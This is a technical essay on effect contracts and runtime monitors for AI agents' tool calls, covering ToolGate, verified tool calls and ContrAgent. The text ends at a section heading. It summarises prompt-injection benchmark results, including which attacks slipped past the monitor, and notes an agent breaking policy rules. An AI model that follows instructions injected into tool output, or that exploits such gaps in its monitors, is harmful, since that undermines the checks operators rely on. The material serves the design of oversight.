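# Effect Contracts for AI Agent Tools: From Logged Calls to Outcomes in the World

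## From a log of calls to a claim about the world

An effect contract states what must be true before anyone calls a software tool, and what the call may or must change. Programmers have attached such statements to subroutines and to the actions of robots for more than fifty years. They now have a new use in AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses what to do next and other software does it.

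The language model only produces text. To act, the agent calls a tool, an operation outside the model such as sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting a file. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, and the surrounding software runs the operation and returns the result as text. The call log is the ordered record of these calls, with their arguments and results.

Many systems for keeping agents within bounds work by checking tool calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that check the arguments of each proposed call, and others that check the order of calls and how values pass from one call to the next. All of these systems depend on somebody's account of what the calls do, because a log records requests and replies but not effects. Suppose a log entry shows a request to delete invoice 17 and the reply "ok". The entry is good evidence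 that the agent asked for the deletion and that some program answered. It doesn't establish whether the invoice is gone, whether anything else was deleted with it or whether a copy survives, because those depend on what is on the disk.

A log of calls can differ from what happened in the world in more than one way. One line of the log may stand for many changes, since a single action by an agent can, as Zhou and Zhang point out, affect several tools, other agents and outside services. If a reply goes missing, the agent does not know whether its message went out, and if it tries again it may repeat an operation that had already worked.

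A log property is a rule that a call log satisfies or breaks, such as "every deletion follows a successful backup", and a program can check it by reading the log. A state property is a claim about the world, such as "no customer record is lost". People nearly always care about the state property but nearly always have only the log to check. An effect contract supplies the missing step from the log property to the state property. Its precondition is what must be true before the call for the contract to apply, and its postcondition is what will then be true after the call.

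### Where the ideas come from

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) considered a computer that controls the turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The computer receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the turnstile. It gets no signal when somebody enters, so the requirement concerns an event that the machine cannot observe. A specification, in their sense, may mention only what the machine shares with its surroundings and constrain only what the machine controls.

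Some facts about the turnstile connect the two, and they hold whatever the computer does: pushes and entries alternate, nobody can push a locked barrier, and hydraulic damping leaves at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next. Given these facts, it is enough to specify that the computer locks the turnstile within 760 milliseconds once the number of pushes equals the number of coins, and that it follows some rules about when it may unlock. Jackson and Zave state the general pattern as an entailment: the specification S and the environment properties E together imply the requirement R.

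The same pattern applies to agents. The log property is S, the effect contracts are E, and the state property is R. In the turnstile example, the pattern breaks if a contractor fits a new turnstile with weaker damping. The software still meets its specification, but some visitors get in without paying.

Jackson and Zave's fact about the lock covers only the case in which lock and unlock signals alternate. About other sequences, they wrote, "We do not know, and therefore must not describe". A precondition similarly marks the limit of what the contract's author knows about the tool.

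Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P{Q}R for preconditions and postconditions. It means that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. Hoare noted that the formula covers only programs that finish. He also gave rules for combining these formulas. If one program's postcondition is the next program's precondition, then the first precondition guarantees the last postcondition once both programs finish. And if an assertion is true before a loop starts and each pass keeps it true, it is true after any number of passes. An agent that keeps calling tools is in effect a loop, and a proof about its log uses an assertion of this kind, called an invariant.

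Two years later Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, gave robot actions a similar form. STRIPS was a planner at the Stanford Research Institute that searched for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. It described each action by a precondition, a delete list and an add list. To push an object from m to n, for example, the robot and the object must both be at m. The delete list removes the statements that they are at m, and the add list adds the statements that they are at n.

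The delete list covers what an action may disturb, clauses that "might no longer be true", while the add list covers what it is sure to achieve, clauses that "are true in the new model". This difference later determines which mistakes in a contract are dangerous. A footnote in the same paper warns readers to distinguish the operator, which changes the planner's description of the world, from the action routine, which moves the robot. Such a description is generally called the model state. A checker reasons about the model state, which may not match the world.

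The word "contract" comes from *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992), which treats a call from one piece of software to another as a deal between a client and a supplier. Meyer's example is a courier in Paris. The client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier does not have to deliver it. In software, a call that violates the precondition reveals a bug in the caller, while a routine that violates its postcondition has a bug itself.

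Meyer wanted the contract to be part of the routine's text, where whoever writes the routine also writes its guarantees. But agents often call tools that another company wrote and runs. Someone outside that company may write the contract, from documentation or from watching the tool, and it is then unclear who is responsible if the contract is false. Formal proof does not settle this. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must prove that each call is safe before the call can run, but it still lists "the tools' descriptions of the world" among the things the parties have to trust.

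### Backup and delete

Suppose an agent tidies a customer database using backup(r), which copies record r, and delete(r), which removes r from the live database. The operator enforces one rule on the log, that every delete(r) follows a successful backup(r). The outcome the operator wants in the world is that every record that existed at the start is still in the live database or among the copies.

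These are the contracts.

| | backup(r) | delete(r) |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | none | a copy of r exists |
| The call may change | the set of copies, by adding r | the live database, by removing r |
| If the tool returns success | r is among the copies | r is not in the live database |

The middle row applies whatever the tool returns, even if it returns nothing. Hoare's formula does not cover a program that never finishes, but a tool contract must, because a deletion that hangs halfway may already have removed the record. The bottom row applies only after the tool reports success. An ordinary deletion tool would also work without the copy that the precondition of delete(r) requires, but the contract guarantees nothing in that case.

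Five sets are enough to state the proof:

- O, the original records
- L, the records now in the live database
- C, the records that now have a copy
- B, the records for which the log contains a successful backup
- D, the records for which the log contains a request to delete, whatever the reply

Anyone can work out B and D from the log. L and C are facts about the world, which the checker can follow only through the contracts. D includes every deletion request, even one with no reply, because the record may well have been deleted even if the connection dropped before the tool could respond. A backup counts only once the tool has returned success.

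With ⊆ for "is contained in" and ∪ for the union of two sets, the state property reads O ⊆ L ∪ C. The invariant that links the log to the world has two clauses:

- the copy clause, B ⊆ C: every record logged as backed up is among the copies
- the deletion clause, O ⊆ L ∪ D: every original record is live or logged as deleted

If both clauses hold, the state property follows at once. The operator's rule guarantees that every record in D is also in B, and therefore

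O ⊆ L ∪ D ⊆ L ∪ B ⊆ L ∪ C.

The deletion clause gives the first link of this chain, the operator's rule the next, and the copy clause the last.

The remaining step is to prove by induction that both clauses hold after every call. Before the first call, the log is empty, so B and D are also empty and the copy clause is trivially true. The deletion clause holds because every original record is live.

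Now suppose that both clauses hold at some point and the agent makes one more call.

Suppose the call is backup(r) and the tool returns success. Then r is added to B. The contract guarantees that r is now also in C and that no other copy has disappeared, so B ⊆ C still holds. The call changes neither L nor D, and the deletion clause still holds. If the tool returns an error or nothing, B stays the same and the contract guarantees that C has lost nothing, so B ⊆ C still holds.

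If the call is instead delete(r), the rule requires a successful backup(r) earlier in the log, so r is in B and, by the copy clause, in C. A copy of r therefore exists, so the precondition is met and the contract applies. Under the contract, only r can have left L. The log now contains a request to delete r, so r is in D, and every original record is still in L or in D. B has not changed and, by the contract, C has lost nothing, so the copy clause also holds.

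The agent has no other tools, so the proof is complete. A third tool would need its own contract and a third case in the induction. The proof doesn't depend on why the agent made a call, so it holds for a careful agent, a confused one, and one following instructions planted in an email, as long as something outside the agent enforces the rule.

### The same log in a different world

In a version of this example with one fact changed, the copies sit on the same disk as the live database, and delete(r) removes everything belonging to r from that disk, including the copies.

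The agent makes a call to back up invoice 17, then a call to delete it, and both return success. The log of these two calls satisfies the rule, but the invoice is no longer in the live database and no copy of it exists.

Most of the proof still holds. The starting point is unaffected, and so is the backup case, since a copy did exist when the backup tool returned. In the delete case, the precondition was met and the deletion clause holds, since invoice 17 left L and entered D. But the proof also relies on the contract's guarantee that a deletion removes nothing from C, and that step fails. After the call, invoice 17 is in B but not in C, so B ⊆ C is false, and the last link of the chain, L ∪ B ⊆ L ∪ C, fails too.

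If the copies were on a separate disk, the same two calls would produce the same two log lines, but the record would be safe. The state property can therefore be true or false given the same log, and we cannot determine which from any rule about these log entries. Only the contract for delete(r) distinguishes the two cases, and here the contract is wrong.

The log property and the deletion clause are still true, so the log still gives the operator a complete list of the records that the agent may have destroyed. That list is useful for an investigation, but it establishes much less than the operator believed, which was that nothing had been destroyed.

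The repair begins with the true contract: delete(r) may remove r from the live database and any copy of r on the same disk. The proof then fails at the delete case, before anyone has run the agent. That failure suggests requiring every delete(r) to follow a successful backup of r to another disk. The log has to show which disk, in the arguments or the result. If B now means "logged as backed up to another disk" and C means "has a copy on another disk", every step of the proof holds again.

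### Which way a contract may err

Hardly any contract describes its tool exactly, so it matters that some errors in a contract are harmless. The backup example uses a table with six cells, but a real database has replicas, triggers, retention rules and settings that change over time.

Hoare's rules of consequence show which errors leave a contract true. If P{Q}R holds, it still holds when P is replaced with a stronger assertion (one that implies P) or R with a weaker one (one that R implies). A contract is therefore still true if its precondition is stronger than necessary or its postcondition is weaker than it could be. Errors in the opposite direction, where the precondition is too weak or the postcondition too strong, make it false.

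When the claim is that nothing bad happens, a weaker contract is one that allows for more changes. Suppose the contract allows for deletions that also wipe copies on the same disk, but the installed version of the tool leaves those copies alone. The operator then buys a second disk unnecessarily, but no data is lost. The original contract allowed for fewer changes than the tool makes, and the invoice was lost.

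A contract can also be unsafe because its precondition is weaker than what the tool requires. The contract for backup(r) has no precondition, but a backup tool might write an empty file over the existing copy and return success when r is not in the live database. If the agent backs up invoice 17, deletes it, and then backs it up again, the log satisfies the rule that every deletion follows a successful backup, but the second backup destroys the only copy. If the contract required r to be in the live database, the proof would need a further rule that no backup(r) comes after delete(r).

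The opposite mistake, a precondition that demands too much, only limits what the operator can prove. The contract for delete(r) requires a copy even though the tool works without one, so the operator cannot prove anything about an agent that deletes a worthless duplicate without first backing it up. The stricter precondition protects data only if somebody makes sure that it holds at every call. If the agent calls the tool when it does not hold, the contract does not specify what happens next, just as the contract of Meyer's courier does not specify what happens to a ten-kilogram parcel.

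To support a claim that a task was done, a contract must state what the call certainly achieves. Suppose a customer has asked the company to remove her record, r, from the live database. The clause "may remove r" cannot show that the record was removed, because a tool that does nothing also satisfies it. The contract must state that r is not in the live database after the tool returns success. For this kind of guarantee, it is safer to promise too little than too much. If the tool returns success as soon as it has queued the deletion, the contract can promise only that a deletion is pending. A contract that promised r was gone would lead the company to tell the customer something false.

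In STRIPS, the list of things a call may change can safely be too long and the list of things it achieves can safely be too short, because both errors weaken the postcondition. Taken far enough, they make it worthless, since "this call may change anything" rules out nothing.

### What the proof leaves unsaid

Even if both contracts are perfect, the proof relies on assumptions that are not in the table. The induction runs over the log entries, so it assumes that the log includes every call that can touch the records or their copies. It also assumes that nobody else interferes, for instance by deleting old backups, and that anything a contract does not mention stays as it was. Agents have lost real data through wrong assumptions about their tools and surroundings. Ciliberto and colleagues formalize the main conditions for such a proof to hold in the world, which they call coverage, fidelity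 and adequacy.

The assumption about unmentioned things is an old way around the frame problem, the difficulty that stating in logic everything an action leaves unchanged is very laborious. The STRIPS planner assumed that an action affects only what its two lists mention. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, called this the "STRIPS assumption" and judged their own solution "vague and flawed". They added that the planner also assumed that only one action happens at a time and that nothing changes except through the planned actions.

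Fikes and Nilsson had a robot, Shakey, to test this on. When Shakey carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner expected, because of faults in the world model, the robot's moving parts, or both. They therefore added a monitor that checked after each step whether the facts that the rest of the plan depended on were true. If they were not, the monitor repeated earlier steps or called for a new plan.

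The operator of the backup agent could do something similar by reading the copy of invoice 17 back after the deletion. This would be too late to save invoice 17, but in time to protect the rest of the database. However, Shakey's monitor relied on the robot's sensor readings without verifying them, and the operator's check has the same weakness. Reading the copy back is another tool call, and if the tool returns a cached version, the check will pass even if the record no longer exists.

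## ToolGate: preconditions and postconditions checked on every call

The proof about the backup agent used the contracts before the agent ran. A program can also use contracts during the run, by testing the precondition before each call and the postcondition after it. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models with large collections of tools. A model may invent an argument, or mistake an empty or malformed reply for a fact, and then base its next steps on it. ToolGate therefore keeps a model state outside the language model, and only a reply that passes a check can change that state.

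### The model state and the contract

The model state S is a set of entries, each with a key, a value and a type. At the start, the system fills it from the user's request. If a user asks for a machine learning tutorial on YouTube, S contains the text of the request along with entries such as platform = YouTube and topic = machine learning.

Each tool t has a contract in Hoare's notation, {P} t {Q}. P is a condition on S alone. For the YouTube search tool, P requires S to contain a query. Q is a condition on S and the tool's result r. For the search tool, Q requires r to contain a list of results in which every video has a title and a web address. A function called Update specifies what to write into S if Q holds.

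Unlike Hoare's postcondition, ToolGate's Q describes the reply, not the state that the call leaves behind.

### From request to update

When the language model needs a tool, it writes a special marker and a short description of the tool. The system searches the whole collection for tools that fit the description and the current state, and keeps the ten closest matches. A small language model then ranks them.

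Next, the system drops every candidate whose P is false in S, and rescales the remaining scores so that they add up to one:

p*(t) = p(t) · 1[P holds for t] / (the sum of p(t′) · 1[P holds for t′] over all candidates t′)

Here p(t) is the ranking score, and the bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose three tools have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and S lacks something that the top tool requires. Its probability drops to zero, and the others rise to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The system then draws a tool at random with these probabilities. (The paper's pseudocode instead tries the permitted candidates one after another.)

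The tool runs and returns r. If r is well formed and satisfies Q, the system updates S and shows the result to the language model. If not, it discards r and leaves S unchanged. In the pseudocode, the system also bars that tool for the rest of the task and tries the next candidate, and the task fails if no candidate passes.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user asks about the weather in New York. The first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, but the postcondition Q also requires a humidity reading, so the system discards a usable answer. A second tool returns the same weather with the humidity, and its result passes.

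Wrongly rejecting a reply from a tool that only looks things up leads to one extra call, but if the tool changes something, discarding its reply does not undo the change. If an email tool sends a message but returns a reply in an unexpected format, S has no record of the message, and the next candidate may send it again.

### Listing a directory

The contract that Liu and colleagues work out most fully is for ListFiles, a simplified tool that lists the files in the current directory. S has a key cwd, which holds the name of that directory, and a key fs, which holds a description of the file system. With S[cwd] for the value stored under cwd, the contract is:

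- P: the directory S[cwd] appears in S[fs]
- Q: r is exactly the listing that S[fs] gives for that directory
- Update: store r in S under the key last_ls

Suppose S[cwd] is /invoices, and S[fs] lists two files there, 16.pdf and 17.pdf. P holds, so the tool may run. It returns 16.pdf and 17.pdf, which matches S[fs], so Q holds and the system stores the listing.

Now a colleague deletes 17.pdf by hand, and the agent lists the directory again. S[fs] still contains both files, because the deletion did not go through one of the agent's tools.

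| The tool returns | Is this true of the disk? | Result of testing Q |
|---|---|---|
| 16.pdf and 17.pdf, from an old cache | no | accepted |
| 16.pdf | yes | rejected |

The system rejects the true listing and, under the pseudocode, bars ListFiles for the rest of the task. Q checks whether the reply r agrees with S, which is a good way to catch an invented listing if S is right. A looser Q that required only a list of file names would accept the true listing, but also any false one.

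### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on two collections of tasks. One of them, ToolBench, has more than 16,000 web services and three groups of tasks (G1, G2 and G3). Its pass rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes. Its win rate is the share of tasks for which a language model picks the agent's solution over a reference agent's.

The other collection is *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025), built on real servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for offering tools to AI applications. Liu and colleagues used three of its six domains: 45 navigation tasks, 33 GitHub repository tasks and 40 financial analysis tasks.

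The ToolGate paper compares ToolGate with five other methods, using four language models (Qwen-3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro). ReACT alternates between reasoning and tool calls. DFSDT, LATS and ToolChain* search through possible sequences of calls, and Tool-Planner adds a separate planning module.

With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 15 of the 33 repository tasks (45.45%), while ToolChain*, the best of the other methods, completed 13 (39.39%). In financial analysis, the figures were 36 tasks (90%) and 34 (85%). Differences of two tasks could easily be due to chance, but ToolGate came first for all four models in all three domains, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

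On ToolBench, ToolGate had the highest pass rate in every comparison but not always the highest win rate. On the G3 tasks, ToolChain* had a higher win rate than ToolGate with both Qwen-3 (83.5% to 82.3%) and DeepSeek (88.8% to 81.3%). With GPT-5.2, the paper's text reports a win-rate lead of about 4–6% for ToolGate over ToolChain*, but the results table shows leads of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points.

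Liu and colleagues also tested ToolGate with one or both checks switched off. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate over the three MCP-Universe domains was 57.0% with both checks, 52.5% without P, 46.2% without Q and 37.6% with neither. So both checks helped, and Q, the check on replies, helped more.

On MCP-Universe, the two checks rejected 29.4% of all calls, 17.6% through P and 11.8% through Q. The most common Q failure, at 6.3% of all calls, was an empty result from a tool that had reported success. Without the check, an agent might carry on as if it had learned something. But an empty result can also be correct. For example, one of Luo and colleagues' repository tasks asks for the number of open bug reports in certain repositories, and a repository may have none.

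The most common reason for failing P, at 8.4% of calls, was an invented value, such as a file ID that does not exist. This seems inconsistent with the pseudocode, which generates a tool's arguments only after P has passed. The program that Liu and colleagues tested presumably checked the arguments as well.

None of the reported measures compares S with the real state of the servers. The evaluators in MCP-Universe do check that state, such as the branches on GitHub for a repository task, but they use it to test the outcome of the task. An agent can complete a task when S contains false entries, or fail it when S is accurate. Also, 85 of the 118 tasks are navigation and financial tasks, which mostly involve looking up places and share prices, so they provide little evidence about tools that change things.

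The experiments also do not show whether the contracts were true. Liu and colleagues write that they used the tools' official documentation, specifications and usage descriptions to "extract structured functional representations". They do not say whether people or a language model did this, and they do not report checking the contracts against the tools' behaviour. Inferring contracts by machine is itself a research problem. The gains from P and Q suggest that the contracts were useful on average, but a false contract can still improve average results if it usually rejects bad replies.

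### A deletion that deletes nothing

Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that ToolGate is safe. They call a contract sound if accepting a result always leaves S in good order:

if P(S), r = Exec(t, S) and Q(S, r), then GoodState(Update(S, r))

Exec(t, S) is the result of running tool t in state S. GoodState means that the entries have the right types and are consistent, for instance that no key appears twice. If every contract is sound and S satisfies GoodState at the start, then by induction it does so throughout the run. Every step is also "safe", meaning that whenever the system accepts a result, Q holds and the new state is the one Update produces. This is true by construction, since the system accepts a result only if Q holds.

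The guarantee is useful for debugging, because every entry in S comes from the user's request or from a reply that passed a known test. But these formulas have no symbol for the world. Exec takes the model state and returns a result, as if the tool ran inside S. ToolGate's proof can therefore only support conclusions about S, unlike the backup proof, where L and C stood for the real records and the real copies.

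A small deletion tool shows the consequence. Let S[live] be the set of records that S lists as present in the database. In ToolGate's form, a contract for deleting record 17 could be:

- P: 17 is in S[live]
- Q: the reply has the status "deleted" and the ID 17
- Update: remove 17 from S[live]

Suppose a programmer forgot the line that performs the deletion, so that the tool only returns the message.

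| | S[live] | Records in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 16, 17 | 16, 17 |
| After the call | 16 | 16, 17 |

P was true, the reply satisfied Q, and S is still well-formed, so the guarantee holds. But record 17 is still in the database, and the agent would report that it was gone. ToolGate would also block later attempts to delete the record with any tool that has this contract, even a working one, because P requires 17 to be in S[live].

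Real services return this kind of reply. According to AWS's documentation for *delete_objects*, which removes files from Amazon's S3 storage service, S3 returns "deleted" even when it cannot find the object. An agent that gets a file's name slightly wrong therefore receives a confirmation while the file remains. The reply is defensible, since no object with the requested name exists afterwards. A stricter Q could catch the mistake by comparing the name in the reply with the names in S, if S is up to date.

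No version of Q can detect the tool that does nothing, because Q depends only on S and the reply, and both are the same whether or not the tool deletes the record. If Q rejected that tool's reply, it would also reject every successful deletion.

### Reading the record back

To tell whether a deletion tool actually deletes anything, the system needs evidence other than the tool's reply. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish between the response channel, through which the agent learns the result of a call, and the effect channel, through which the call changes the world. They give each action a verifier that reads the affected resource without changing it and returns true, false or unknown.

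After a request to delete record 17, a verifier would look up the record in the database. If it is still there, the verdict is false, and the system should leave 17 in S[live], whatever the deletion tool returned. If the lookup is inconclusive, the system can wait and try again.

The algorithm that Mansoor and colleagues tested uses the verifier only when the reply is ambiguous, for example after a timeout. If the tool reports success, the algorithm accepts the report without checking it, so it would miss the idle deletion tool just as ToolGate does. To catch that tool, the system would also have to read the record back after reported successes, which would add at least one call for each change.

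Their experiments do show that reading before a retry helps when a reply goes missing. They used a simulator with two tasks and one language model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and ran each setting 25 times. One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest rate of simulated faults, an agent that retried after an error without checking duplicated an action in 72% of runs, compared with 20% for an agent that checked first. On the other task, recording an invoice, the rates were 76% and 20%.

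A separate read can still mislead if it returns old data. Many databases keep several copies that take time to agree, so a lookup straight after a deletion may still find the record. The verifier must also test everything that matters. Mansoor and colleagues warn that a check for whether a row exists will pass a half-written row, yet the postcondition they print for the customer task covers only the customer's status and activation time, not the welcome message. People have to write these conditions by hand because, as Mansoor and colleagues note, a system cannot work them out from the API call alone.

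A read also provides evidence only about the data it covers. Finding that record 17 is gone confirms that the deletion achieved its purpose, but it doesn't show whether the call also removed record 16 or the backup of record 17. To show that nothing else was lost, the verifier would have to read everything the call could have changed, which requires a contract that correctly identifies all of it.

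## ContrAgent: contracts with an assumption and a guarantee

ToolGate's contracts describe tools, but a contract can also describe the agent. An assume-guarantee contract for an agent states what the agent must do (the guarantee) as long as the services around it behave in a specified way (the assumption).

The idea suits industries in which many companies build one product. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) discuss car and aircraft makers, which assemble parts from many suppliers, in *Contracts for System Design*. They write that problems often arise because nobody has fully described the conditions in which a part will be used. An explicit assumption exposes these gaps early and helps settle who is responsible for what.

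### Satisfying, refining and combining contracts

The definition uses sets of behaviours. For an agent, a behaviour is one complete call log. A contract is a triple (V, A, G), where V lists the variables that the contract mentions, A is the set of behaviours in which the surroundings do their part, and G is the set in which the component does its part. A component with the set of behaviours M satisfies the contract if every behaviour in both M and A is also in G:

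M ∩ A ⊆ G

Behaviours outside A cannot break the contract, so we can add them all to G without changing which components satisfy the contract. The result, G ∪ not-A, is the saturated form of the guarantee, and it makes contracts easier to compare and combine.

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) defines both operations. One contract refines another if it assumes less and guarantees more, so its A is larger and its G is smaller. A component that satisfies the first contract also satisfies the second. For example, "no refund exceeds $30" refines "if the policy service works, no refund exceeds $42". Hoare's rules of consequence have the same form, with the precondition in the role of the assumption.

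The composition of two contracts describes the system built from both components:

- G = G₁ ∩ G₂
- A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not-(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The second formula looks odd, but it lets one component's guarantee take care of the other's assumption. Let D be the behaviours in which the policy service always supplies valid authorisation data, and L those in which every refund is within the limit. The agent assumes D, and its saturated guarantee is L ∪ not-D. The policy service assumes nothing and guarantees D. Together they guarantee

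(L ∪ not-D) ∩ D = L ∩ D

and their joint assumption is D ∪ not-(L ∩ D), which contains every behaviour. The combined system thus promises refunds within the limit, with no assumption left over. Delahaye and Caillaud prove that this is sound whenever each component satisfies its own contract. But someone now has to vouch for the policy service.

### Temporal rules and unfinished logs

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies these contracts to AI agents in a system called ContrAgent. Two of its three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software ContrAgent builds on.

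The agent is the component under contract, and V is a list of yes-or-no tests that a program can run on a log entry. Some tests depend on what the agent does, such as whether it called the refund tool and for how much. Others depend on its surroundings, such as whether a tool's reply matches a pattern. The assumption may use only tests of the surroundings, while the guarantee may use both kinds.

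Both A and G are formulas in temporal logic over finite logs, which adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | Meaning at a given log entry |
|---|---|
| next p | there is a next entry, and p holds there |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later entry |
| always p | p holds now and at every later entry |
| p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every entry before that |

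For a finished log, every formula is either true or false. While a log is unfinished, later calls may change the answer, so ContrAgent uses four verdicts. A formula is permanently true if every possible continuation satisfies it, and permanently false if every continuation violates it. Otherwise it is currently true or currently false, depending on what the answer would be if the agent stopped now.

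The rule "always, if there is a refund, then eventually a confirmation" is currently true at the start. A refund makes it currently false, and a confirmation then makes it currently true again. The rule "always, no refund exceeds $42" is also currently true at the start, but a $50 refund makes it permanently false.

ContrAgent then combines the verdicts on A and G into one status for the contract:

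- IDLE if A is permanently false
- FAIL if G is permanently false and A is not
- ACTIVE in all other cases

When the session ends, the status is IDLE if the log violates A, FAIL if it satisfies A but violates G, and ACTIVE if it satisfies both. A missing confirmation therefore causes a FAIL only when the session ends.

### Three refund logs

Suppose an agent has a tool check_policy, which asks the policy service whether a refund is allowed, and a tool refund, which pays it. Two of Xiao and colleagues' examples combine into this contract:

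- A: always, a reply from check_policy contains a valid authorisation record
- G: no refund comes before an approval, and no refund exceeds $42

Here are three recorded logs, each with two calls.

| | Compliant | Guarantee broken | Assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to check_policy | approved | approved | empty record |
| Next call | refund of $40 | refund of $50 | refund of $50 |
| A | currently true | currently true | permanently false |
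| G | currently true | permanently false | permanently false |
| Status | ACTIVE | FAIL | IDLE |

If ContrAgent supervises the agent live, it rejects the $50 refund in the middle column before the tool runs and sends the agent a message naming the broken contract. In the right-hand column, it can withhold the empty record from the agent.

The status IDLE means that the surroundings broke the assumption, so this contract does not count the refund against the agent. We can't tell from IDLE how much the company paid out, because the status would be the same for $50, $5,000 or nothing.

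ContrAgent ranks FAIL lowest and IDLE highest, and the agent's overall score is the lowest status among its contracts, so an IDLE contract never lowers the agent's score. If the agent has a second contract that is ACTIVE, the score is ACTIVE, just as if no assumption had failed. A separate score for the surroundings, which takes the highest status, shows the failed assumption, but an operator who looks only at the agent's score can miss it.

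The assumption can also be false without the monitor detecting it. "Valid" has to be a test that a program can run on the reply, such as checking that the record has the right fields and identifies the right order. If the policy service approves the wrong customer in a well-formed record, the log still satisfies A and the contract stays ACTIVE.

### From refund calls to the company's account

Even the compliant log shows only a request for $40 and a reply. Suppose the refund tool's own code retries after a timeout and pays twice. $80 leaves the account, but the log still shows one refund of $40. No assumption in ContrAgent can rule this out directly, because assumptions are built from tests on the log, which doesn't contain the account balance.

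To reach a conclusion about the account, we need a contract for the tools as well:

- refund(order, x) may take at most x dollars out of the account, whatever it returns
- no other tool may take money out of the account

The agent's guarantee also needs a clause limiting the number of refunds, since three refunds of $40 would each fall within the $42 limit. ContrAgent can count calls, so the operator can add "at most one refund per session". With both additions, at most $42 leaves the account through the agent's tools in a session.

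In contract theory, the *quotient* operation, which *Pacti* (2023) includes among its tools for system design, takes the contract for the whole system and the contract for one part, and gives the contract for the remaining part. Here the whole system must lose at most $42, and the agent promises at most one refund call of at most $42. The tools' contract is then to take out no more than $42 whenever the agent keeps this promise. From this, the operator knows what to demand of the tools, but not whether they comply. Checking each tool on its own is also not enough if several tools draw on the same account, a problem that Ciliberto and colleagues treat formally.

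### Writing the contracts

People can write ContrAgent's formulas by hand, but Xiao and colleagues mostly start from policy documents. A language model turns each rule into a formula with placeholders, and an ordinary program replaces the placeholders with tests from a fixed list. The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review.

Before the contracts are used, ContrAgent checks whether all those in the library can be satisfied at once. If one contract requires a confirmation email after every refund and another forbids all email, the check reports a conflict if a refund is also required. It cannot detect that a rule is missing or that a consistent formula misstates the policy.

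No language model takes part in the check during a run. The program updates what remains of each formula after every log entry, so the same log always gives the same status. In the prompt-injection tests described below, each call took about 0.16 milliseconds to check.

### What the experiments show

The live experiment used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and hotels. Each task has a written procedure and a label for whether that procedure permits the customer's request. Xiao and colleagues used 40 tasks per domain, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, and averaged the results over three trials.

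| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68%, since blocking bad calls doesn't make the agent more capable.

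These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from SOPBench's procedures, which are supplied as trees of precise conditions. Few companies have their policies in that form. The contracts did less well on recorded runs, where they caught 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs from 23 models. Xiao and colleagues attribute almost all the misses to gaps in what the contracts cover.

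AgentDojo, another benchmark, tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page that the agent reads. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded runs of 22 models. ContrAgent blocked a call with side effects if its target came from a tool's output, was not named by the user, and was not among the task's legitimate targets. This cut the rate of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. But the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which an operator would not have for a new request. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these only changed what the agent told the user.

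The rate fell to 1.7% with contracts mined from the same attacks used to test them, so Xiao and colleagues rightly treat this figure as a diagnostic.

On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent sessions, ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct.

The results on τ²-bench are the most relevant to the difference between a log property and a state property. This benchmark scores customer-service agents by the final state of a database. Xiao and colleagues added 37 policy rules that a program can check from the calls alone. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but on each of those tasks it broke at least one rule in at least one attempt.

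Most of this is due to one rule in the policies, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97–99% of its successful runs. Without that rule, the model met both standards on 59% of retail tasks, 26% of airline tasks and 19% of telecom tasks. An agent can therefore break a rule about its log and still leave the database in the right state, whereas the backup agent obeyed its rule and lost the invoice.

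None of these experiments measures what happens when a tool behaves differently from its description. Xiao and colleagues state that ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report every event faithfully, and that it can enforce only rules that can be checked from the structure of the calls. For instance, it doesn't catch harmful free text, and its test for injected values can miss a value that the model has reworded. The experiments used contracts that people had reviewed, so it is still unknown whether a machine can translate policies correctly on its own.

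### Contracts that hold with some probability

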